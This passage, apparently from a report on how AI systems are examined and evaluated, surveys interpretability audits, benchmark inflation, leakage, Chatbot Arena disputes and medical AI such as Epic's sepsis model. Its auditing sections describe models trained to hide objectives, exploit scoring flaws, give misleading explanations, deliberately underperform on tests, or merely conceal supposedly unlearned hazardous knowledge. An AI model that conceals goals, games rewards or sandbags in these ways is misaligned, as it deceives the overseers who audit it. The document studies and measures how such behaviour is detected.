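*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more elaborate version, the Jacobian lens, designed to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The researchers report that it uncovered reasoning absent from the model's output. The method averages slopes over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain in *Circuits Updates* (2026) that some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. Their improved version groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that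 give poor readings.

Two newer tools are themselves language models. An activation oracle takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them, such as "Is the model hiding something?". A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation without needing a question. Both are easy to use, but each is also a black box that the examiner has to trust.

A fluent description also doesn't prove that a tool has found anything. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. They want researchers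 to compare every explanation with explicit alternatives and to state how uncertain it is. Researchers can also apply the randomisation test for saliency maps to these tools.

### Hidden objectives and AuditBench

The output of these tools can look sensible without helping an examiner. To test whether the tools help, researchers train a secret into a model and see who can discover it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers are scored and to conceal that objective. They then had four teams investigate the model without knowing what to look for, and three found the objective. Karvonen and colleagues count this among the experiments in which tools that read activations clearly helped. But four teams are too few to measure how much each tool contributes, and people who know the answer can't repeat the test.

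In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an AI agent that could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They gave each copy of the open model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or flattering the user. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the model not to admit it. These combinations produced 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

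With ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without looking inside the target model. In this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The gain depended on the helper. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone and often didn't use the tool at all.

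White-box tools helped less, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models trained with documents and the milder method of discouraging admissions, five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On models trained with conversations and the same milder method, the tools made almost no difference. With the stronger method, the agent did 3 to 4 points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. One tool, which alters activations to make the model more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 percent. It often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then pursued.

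Some successes don't show in the averages. One set of documents had made a model sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which helped the agent succeed in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, but in 15 with the best black-box tools.

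The agent also missed evidence it already had. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert or a stronger model than Haiku might have followed this up. AuditBench therefore measures how well a particular agent uses a tool, and a better agent may be able to do much more with the same tool.

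### Pando and the limit on what a tool can add

A white-box tool can look useful only because the examiner didn't ask the model the right questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate the tool's real benefit from the effect of poor questioning. They trained 720 copies of a small, two-billion-parameter model to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, based on a description with ten details. Each copy followed a secret rule that used one to four of the details. A third of the copies learned to give the true reason for their answers, a third learned to give a confident reason based on irrelevant details, and the rest learned to give no reason.

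An AI examiner saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. It could also receive the model's own explanation or the output of one white-box tool. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were correct:

| What the examiner received | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
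| Plus slopes | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus a sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanation was faithful, reading it worked best, though the two gradient methods, slopes and relevance patching, still improved on the ten decisions alone. When the explanation was missing or misleading, the gradient methods worked best, adding roughly 3 to 5 points. The sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any of the three cases.

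Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on the gain from any white-box tool. Let D be the decisions the examiner has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Write Acc for the accuracy of the best possible examiner with the information in brackets. Then

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √( ½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The term I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. For comparison, learning the result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69. A tool that provides 0.02 can raise the best possible accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If a tool only repeats what the examiner could have worked out from the model's answers and explanation, both I and the gain in accuracy are zero.

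A perfect examiner always picks the more probable answer, so accuracy depends on how far the probability of "yes" is from one half. A tool can help only by changing that probability. The upper limit follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how far a given amount of information can move the probability on average. The lower limit is zero because a perfect examiner can ignore a useless tool. Real examiners sometimes fail to do so, as AuditBench showed. They can also gain more than the upper limit allows, because a tool may point out something in the answers that they missed.

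Most of the tools seem to have failed because they showed what the model was reading about instead of what it was using. In the car scenario, the logit lens's score for a detail depended mostly on which detail it was and hardly at all on whether the secret rule used it. The score from relevance patching depended mostly on whether the rule used the detail.

The Pando models have two billion parameters and were trained to answer yes or no, so they differ greatly from commercial chatbots, and the training may have damaged them. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, tested 80 of the models and found that their chat quality had fallen to 85.7 percent of the original model's. When they retrained the models more gently, the logit lens improved most on those that regained the most general ability. Pando may therefore understate how well at least that tool works.

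### CHIVE and behaviour that nobody planted

AuditBench and Pando both planted the behaviour to be found, which can leave traces that make the search easier. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to study behaviour that arises by itself. It collects a model's replies to tens of thousands of prompts, most from real users, picks out odd behaviour and changes the prompt to find the cause.

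One prompt asked the open model Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function that picks a random number. The function's two inputs were called "max" and "min", and the model gave the wrong range for the result in 26 of 30 replies. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 replies contained the error, which showed that the misleading names had caused it.

Cases like this provide a test with known answers. An AI predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated whether the change would strongly affect the behaviour. It could also use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the three tools improved its predictions. On 1,294 cases from Gemma 3 27B, the tools changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all the settings tried, and every difference could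 have been due to chance. The tools didn't help predictors from OpenAI or Google either. Claude Fable 5 tried overnight to improve the instructions and settings, also without success, so a weak predictor is probably not the main reason for these results.

The tools usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but left out the connection between them. In cases where the change mattered, the natural-language autoencoder stated that one caused the other only 0.6 percent of the time. With a planted secret, an examiner can look for unexpected concepts that are active in the model, such as a forbidden word that nobody has mentioned. In natural behaviour, the cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, and the tool only confirms that the model has read it.

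CHIVE's negative result covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor change the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. An examiner with full white-box access can change both. The test also covers only behaviour that a change to the prompt can explain. An examiner hardly needs a tool to study such behaviour, because anyone with black-box access can change the prompt and count the results.

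### When a model's words can't be trusted

The case for looking inside is strongest where black-box methods fail. Jordan Taylor and colleagues found in 2025 that black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. An examiner also can't easily tell, by changing a prompt, whether a model's unspoken awareness of being tested affected its behavior. In Pando, the examiner did slightly worse with misleading explanations than without them, but relevance patching still helped.

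Unfortunately, these are also the cases where nobody can check the tool. Karvonen and colleagues note that when Anthropic uses interpretability tools to look for a model's unspoken awareness that it is being tested, it hedges most of the examples it publishes. Their own results justify the caution, since a tool that can't explain a misread function may also fail to explain a concealed motive. An examiner should treat these tools' output as a lead and test it by changing something in the model and observing the effect.

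In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models answered fewer questions correctly after this training, which suggested that it had worked. But by following individual neurons, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the training methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relied only on the test scores could have released such a model believing the knowledge was gone.

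## How a model was evaluated

Most people who buy an AI system, or whose lives it affects, can't examine its parameters. They get a figure such as "98 percent accurate". To judge that figure, they need the evaluation protocol, including who labelled the test data, how uncertain the result is and who paid for the test. Any omission from the protocol can hide something that inflates the figure.

### Workado's 98.3 percent

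Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98.3 percent accuracy and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, disputed this account in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, issued in August 2025.

Students in Norway, not Workado, built the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for free. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, then tested it on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two. The 98.3 percent result came from academic text. The students' best result on non-academic text, which is what Workado's customers mostly submitted, was 74.5 percent. Workado never ran its own test on non-academic text, or on text from the other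 chatbots named in its advertisements.

The case also shows how easily people confuse measures. The FTC's press release gave the accuracy on general-purpose content as "just 53 percent", and an official compared the tool to a coin toss. But in the complaint, 53.2 percent is the share of AI-written texts that the detector caught. Accuracy covers the human-written texts too. If half the texts in that test were AI-written and both figures come from the same test, the detector was right about roughly 96 percent of the human-written texts:

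(53.2 + 95.8) / 2 = 74.5

This detector would wrongly flag about 4 percent of human writers, compared with half for a coin flip. A student accused of cheating cares most about that error, while an editor trying to keep out AI-written articles cares more about the 47 percent that the detector misses.

The FTC voted three to zero to approve a final order in the case. Under the terms in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado needs competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. It must keep that evidence and post a description of it online within a day of making the claim.

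### Less than one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement generated by an AI. In a September 2024 press release, the Texas Attorney General called the company's figures "likely inaccurate" but gave no corrected rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, according to Fierce Healthcare, and said the press release misrepresented the two sides' agreement, which imposes no financial penalty.

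The public can't tell who is right, but it can ask how many severe hallucinations the company's method misses. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company selects summaries at random, a second AI flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews the flagged summaries. On this description, the physician never sees an error that the second AI overlooks. If the second AI overlooked nine in ten severe hallucinations, the true rate would be ten times the measured rate.

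"Per 100,000" could also refer to either summaries or single statements. If a summary contains 20 statements, one error in 100,000 statements means one in 5,000 summaries. By the 3/n rule for tests that find no errors, even a perfect reviewer would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to support the claim. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so a check of that size was at least possible.

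According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), whenever Pieces uses such a measure in advertising over a five-year period, it must disclose what the measure means and how the company calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Disclosure would let a hospital find problems like the ones above for itself, whereas with an audit the hospital would have to trust the auditor's check.

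### Labels, rivals and small samples

Someone has to decide the right answers for every test. The Norwegian students knew which abstracts ChatGPT had written, but in medicine the reference answer is often a doctor's opinion, and doctors disagree about hard cases. Leaving those cases out makes a model look better. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) mentions a study of autism diagnosis that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Suppose a model gets 98 percent of 800 clear cases right and 60 percent of 200 borderline ones. Its accuracy on all 1,000 cases is 90.4 percent, but testing it only on the clear cases would give 98 percent.

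Comparisons can mislead in a similar way. If a developer spends weeks adjusting a new model but runs the competing model on default settings, part of the reported improvement will come from the extra effort.

A figure also needs a margin of error. If a detector classifies 49 of 50 test texts correctly, it scores 98 percent, but its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 89 to nearly 100 percent. With 4,900 correct out of 5,000, the range is 97.6 to 98.4 percent.

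### The best of many tries

Suppose a developer trains several versions of a model, each of which would get 90 percent of an endless supply of questions right. On a test of 500 questions, luck typically moves a score up or down by

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, the published figure rises with the number of versions, although none of them is better than the others:

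| Versions tried | Average of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% |
| 5 | 91.6% |
| 20 | 92.5% |
| 100 | 93.4% |

The developer can remove this inflation by testing the winning version on 500 new questions, where it will score 90 percent on average. Readers can't correct for the inflation unless they know how many versions the developer compared.

The table assumes that each version's luck is independent of the others', but versions of the same model tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces the inflation. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how large a lead has to be before it counts as evidence of a better model. In its examples, a lead chosen from 27 related versions has to be as large as one chosen from 5 to 19 independent versions. The correction therefore depends on how alike the versions are as well as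 how many there are.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Yang and Chen chose the number 27 because of a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 percent of the votes between them, and one that leads by 11 points wins about 52 percent.

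*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many unreleased models and publish only the score they chose. The researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also ran a simulation but described its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

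Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In Arena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and Arena said it would disappear as new votes arrived. It added that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for.

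Much of the disagreement is about what counts as inflation. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes picking a variant that got lucky from picking one that voters prefer, and defends the second as part of a benchmark's job. Arena is right that fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but the score still benefits from choosing, out of 27 variants, the one that appeals most to the site's visitors, who may not want what a hospital or a programmer wants. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response didn't address this kind of cherry-picking, and thought the unpublished scores would help people judge how well a company builds models. If two identical copies of a model can land five places apart by chance, a five-place difference is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

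Arena has since changed some rules. In May 2025, LMArena said in its *Leaderboard Policy* that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after release. Since April 2026, a company that gets an early score for an unreleased model has had to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. But according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately.

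Arena also earns money from the companies it ranks. It sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and The Next Web (2026) reported that annualized revenue from this service had reached 30 million dollars within months and had more than tripled since. Readers should know this, just as investors should know who pays a credit rating agency, though it doesn't prove that any ranking is biased.

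Even without hidden variants, most small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of models ranked next to each other on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed questions. They divided each gap in score by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. A ratio of about 1.64 is the usual minimum for evidence that the higher-ranked model is better. The median ratio was 0.17, and only three pairs reached that minimum. One of the three would fall short if the higher-ranked model's developer had secretly tried three or more versions. Adjacent models in a long list are bound to have close scores, so this doesn't undermine comparisons between models that are far apart.

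### Leakage

A test set measures how well a model handles new cases only if information about the test cases stayed out of training. Researchers call it leakage when such information gets in. If 300 of the bank's 2,000 test loans also appear in the training set and the model has memorised them, it will score 83 percent on the test even if it is correct for only 80 percent of new applicants.

Copies are the simplest form. Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, distinguish eight types, which fall into three groups:

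- The researchers don't keep training and test data apart. They may have no test set at all, leave duplicates in both sets, or use all the data to fill in missing values or choose which inputs to keep.
- The model uses an input it shouldn't have. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test cases differ from the cases that the claim is about. They may come from before the training data, from the same patients, or from an unrepresentative sample.

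The bank could easily make the mistake in the middle group by including the number of reminder letters it sent each borrower. That number would predict default very well in old records, but a new applicant hasn't received any letters yet.

In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together had found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024 their tally, on the web page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review found problems in 156 of 171 papers in law, and another found them in 11 of 58 in software engineering. These figures don't give the overall share of papers with leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews that had found errors rather than sampling papers at random. They regard the total as a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

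Prestigious journals don't reliably catch leakage. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that other researchers had cited more than 600 times before anyone discovered the problem.

### Contaminated benchmarks

For language models, the same problem is called contamination. Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are on the internet, where developers also collect training text. A model that would score 70 percent on a 1,000-question benchmark it had never seen will score about 76 percent if it has memorised the answers to 200 of the questions.

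Developers can search their training text for test questions and delete exact copies, but translations, paraphrases and forum discussions of the answers are harder to find. Outsiders usually can't search, because black-box access doesn't include the training data. They can write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score falls. They can also keep the questions secret, but then other people can't check whether the questions are any good. Arena's constant supply of new requests from visitors also helps guard against memorised answers.

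Even when a benchmark uses new questions, a developer can train a model on very similar material. Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from the same kind of requests. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent more than doubled the win rate, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI as the judge. The result therefore doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live site, only that a benchmark score can double without a comparable improvement elsewhere.

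### Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

A precise score may still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. A benchmark for "reasoning" might consist of school mathematics problems in English. A model could fail them because it misreads the language, makes an arithmetic error or writes "72 dollars" where the scoring program accepts only "72". It could also pass by recognising familiar types of problem. In either case, a hospital could not learn from the score whether the model can reason about a patient.

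*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviews 445 articles about language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. It warns that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading if the benchmark has low construct validity, meaning that its tasks are only weakly linked to the qualities they are supposed to measure. These weak links can distort research and policy. The paper offers a checklist to help people build better benchmarks.

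Researchers can also use data to check validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two such checks from the social sciences and applies them to 56 benchmarks. Convergent validity means that models which do well on one test of a quality also do well on other tests of it. Discriminant validity means that scores on a test track scores on tests of unrelated qualities less closely. If a "safety" benchmark ranks models in nearly the same order as a general knowledge quiz, it may mostly measure how capable the models are.

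### The evidence behind medical AI

A regulator has to authorise medical devices, and manufacturers of AI-enabled devices in the US usually get this authorisation by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counted 1,614 authorisations by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to June 2026, of which 96.2 percent went through this route, called 510(k).

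The manufacturer doesn't have to run a new study showing that the device helps patients. If device C resembles B and B resembles A, C can reach hospitals even if nobody ever tested A rigorously. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* criticises this clearance route for passing gaps in evidence from one device to the next. It found that only 3 of the 1,357 cleared devices had been tested on patient outcomes.

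*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises an earlier review of 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. In that review, 24 percent of the devices had no clinical performance study. Only 8 percent of the studies were prospective, meaning that researchers set them up before collecting the data, and 2 percent were randomised trials. Devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled.

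The recall figure doesn't prove that better testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that skip validation may also be careless in other ways. Not every device needs a randomised trial. A good study of accuracy may be enough for a program that sharpens a scan for a radiologist, which carries less risk than one that decides who gets a scan. But a hospital shouldn't take FDA clearance as proof that a device improves patients' health.

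### What a sound protocol includes

A good evaluation tests the model on data from a different place or time than its training data. The bank could test its loan model on borrowers in another region, or on loans made after those in the training set. Ideally, someone other than the developer holds the test data. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that impartial organisers of prediction contests withhold the test set until the contest ends, whereas most scientists have access to all the data while they build the model.

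It also includes a simple baseline. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found leakage in the four that compared complex models with logistic regression, the kind of formula the bank uses. In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. In another, they had used inputs that stood in for the outcome. All four papers had reported that the complex models did better, but once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, those models were not substantively better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan couldn't have found these errors by reading the papers alone, which is a reason to give code and data to whoever checks a result.

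The testers should write down their plan before they see any results: the measure, the cut-off, which cases they will exclude and how many versions they will try. Otherwise they can keep looking until something seems impressive. If they make 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of a false success, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent

Checklists can help. *REFORMS* (2023) has 32 questions agreed on by 19 researchers from several fields, and Kapoor and Narayanan's "model info sheet" has 21 questions about leakage. People can still give false answers, but a precise false statement is easier to catch than an omission. For a language model, the plan should also describe how the testers will check for evaluation awareness.

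Finally, the testers should report results for each group of people the model will be used on. Suppose 95 percent of the texts sent to a detector come from native English speakers, and it classifies 99 percent of those correctly but only 79 percent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 98 percent. Developers of medical devices rarely publish such breakdowns. In a study of 692 AI devices summarised by *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, only 3.6 percent of the public evidence summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity.

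A test has to be larger to give reliable results for small groups. If the detector's test set contains 1,000 texts, only 50 come from non-native speakers, and the margin of error on the 79 percent is about 11 percentage points. With 10,000 texts, the margin falls to under 4. Testers therefore have to choose the test's size based on the smallest group before they collect the data.

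## How a model will be used

How often a model's warnings are right in a hospital depends on how common the illness is among that hospital's patients. The model's accuracy therefore varies from one place to another, and a hospital can't determine it from a test report alone, even a sound one. The value of a correct warning depends on who receives it and what they do next.

### Why a flag means less when cases are rare

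Two figures describe the errors of a model that flags cases. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. A nurse who receives an alert needs a third figure, the chance that this alert is right. Statisticians call it the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

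The base rate is the share of people who have the condition. The part before the division sign gives the correct flags, and the part after it gives all flags. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent, and a hospital runs it on 1,000 people:

| | 500 people are ill | 20 people are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 450 | 18 |
| False flags | 50 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | about 16% |

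The model is right about 900 of the 1,000 people in each column. But when only 2 percent are ill, it flags 18 of the 20 sick people and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so false alarms outnumber correct ones by more than five to one.

The share of correct flags from Workado's detector also depends on how many of the texts are AI-written. The detector caught 53.2 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged about 4 percent of human ones. If half the texts are AI-written, about 93 percent of its flags are right. In a class where one essay in twenty is AI-written, only 40 percent of its flags are right.

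### What outsiders found when they tested Epic's sepsis model

Epic sells the software that many US hospitals use to keep their records. Its sepsis tool, which CJR cites as a cautionary example for reporters, runs inside that software and scores each patient every 15 minutes. The hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

Epic's internal documents gave the model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test, covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. They measured an AUC of 0.63, where guessing scores 0.5. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, the stays divided like this:

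| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of the hospital stays it flagged involved sepsis. Doctors were already treating most of the patients it flagged correctly. In 183 of the 843 correctly flagged cases, the patient had not received antibiotics in time, so an alert had a clear chance of changing the treatment in about one in 38 flagged stays.

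Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low cut-off, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. It also said that hospitals must tune the tool before using it, and that the tool would probably have found those 183 patients in real use, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic is right that a higher cut-off reduces false alarms, but it can't reduce the 1,709 missed cases or change the AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off.

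Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but thought its definition was too imprecise to be useful to doctors because it relied on billing codes alone.

The inputs may explain more of it. The original model used antibiotics as a predictor, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably already suspects an infection. Researchers quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) think the model partly repeats such suspicions back to the doctor. This would be a form of leakage, like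 the reminder letters in the bank's records. In their study, the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87 percent of the time with data from the whole stay, but only 62 percent with earlier data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a new version in 2022. It adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reported. It also replaced the original formula with a large set of decision trees and let hospitals retrain the model on their own patients. In 2026, Wong and colleagues published a test on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare them fairly, the researchers set the cut-off in each place so that the model caught 60 percent of cases:

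| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Cut-off needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site. MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, had the highest AUC, but its flags were less likely to be correct than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases if it had used Emory's cut-off.

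The 60 percent figure also overstates how many cases the model caught. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42 percent.

Two other studies from 2026 show how much results depend on the method of counting. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran a retrained copy of the model at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians its scores. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they applied, and the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

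*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, reports a test of the version without retraining at three hospitals around Boston. Judging each stay by its highest relevant score gave an AUC of 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. Checking at each hour of a stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The second count is closer to what staff experience, because they must respond to alerts as they arrive.

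The new model hasn't created the "insurmountable barriers" to local testing that a 2021 editorial, quoted by Fierce Healthcare, warned might come with more complex models. Hospitals could test it using its scores and their own patient records, without understanding what its trees compute. Epic told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that it advises local validation.

### Population and cut-off

The original model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Performance also varies with patients' age within a hospital. At the cut-off Tuttle and colleagues used, the revised model caught 67 percent of cases in patients over 69 but 35 percent in patients under 34, although the younger group had only 54 cases.

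To set a cut-off, a hospital has to compare the harm of the two kinds of error. Let H be the harm that a timely alert would prevent in a patient with sepsis, and C the cost of checking a patient who doesn't have it. An alert is worth sending when

risk × H > (1 − risk) × C

which is the same as

risk > C / (C + H)

If H is 19 times C, the hospital should send an alert whenever the risk exceeds 5 percent, even though 19 out of 20 alerts for patients right at the cut-off will be false. A low PPV is therefore not a fault in itself, but it becomes one when the checks are a greater burden than the hospital assumed, for instance because tired nurses start to ignore alerts.

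The hospital can't just set Epic's score to 5, because the scores aren't probabilities. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60 percent risk. Someone has to use local records to work out what risk each score corresponds to.

### Who acts on the output

A model with many false alarms can still help if its alerts reach the right people. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model* that, in a study at MetroHealth, Epic's sepsis warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes without an increase in harmful treatment. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as the treating clinicians. The study appeared in 2021, so it evaluated the original model, though that model may have worked better at MetroHealth than at Michigan.

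Muting repeated alerts is a common way to reduce the burden on staff, and Wong and colleagues recommend it. But Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause after each alert and found that the hour-by-hour AUC fell to 0.53. They suspect that early false alarms muted later, correct alerts for the same patients. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore test the model with muting in place.

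### Whether human oversight corrects errors

Organisations often respond to worries about a model by promising that a person will make the final decision. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people are bad at overseeing models. They tend to defer to wrong outputs, which researchers call automation bias, and when they do overrule a model, the model was often right. He also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because the agency can point to the person overseeing them and the vendor can blame that person for any harm.

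In the trial, biased models misled clinicians even with heatmaps to warn them, which supports the first objection. Working conditions make the task harder. Hindi reports in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) that Green told the Financial Times overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review.

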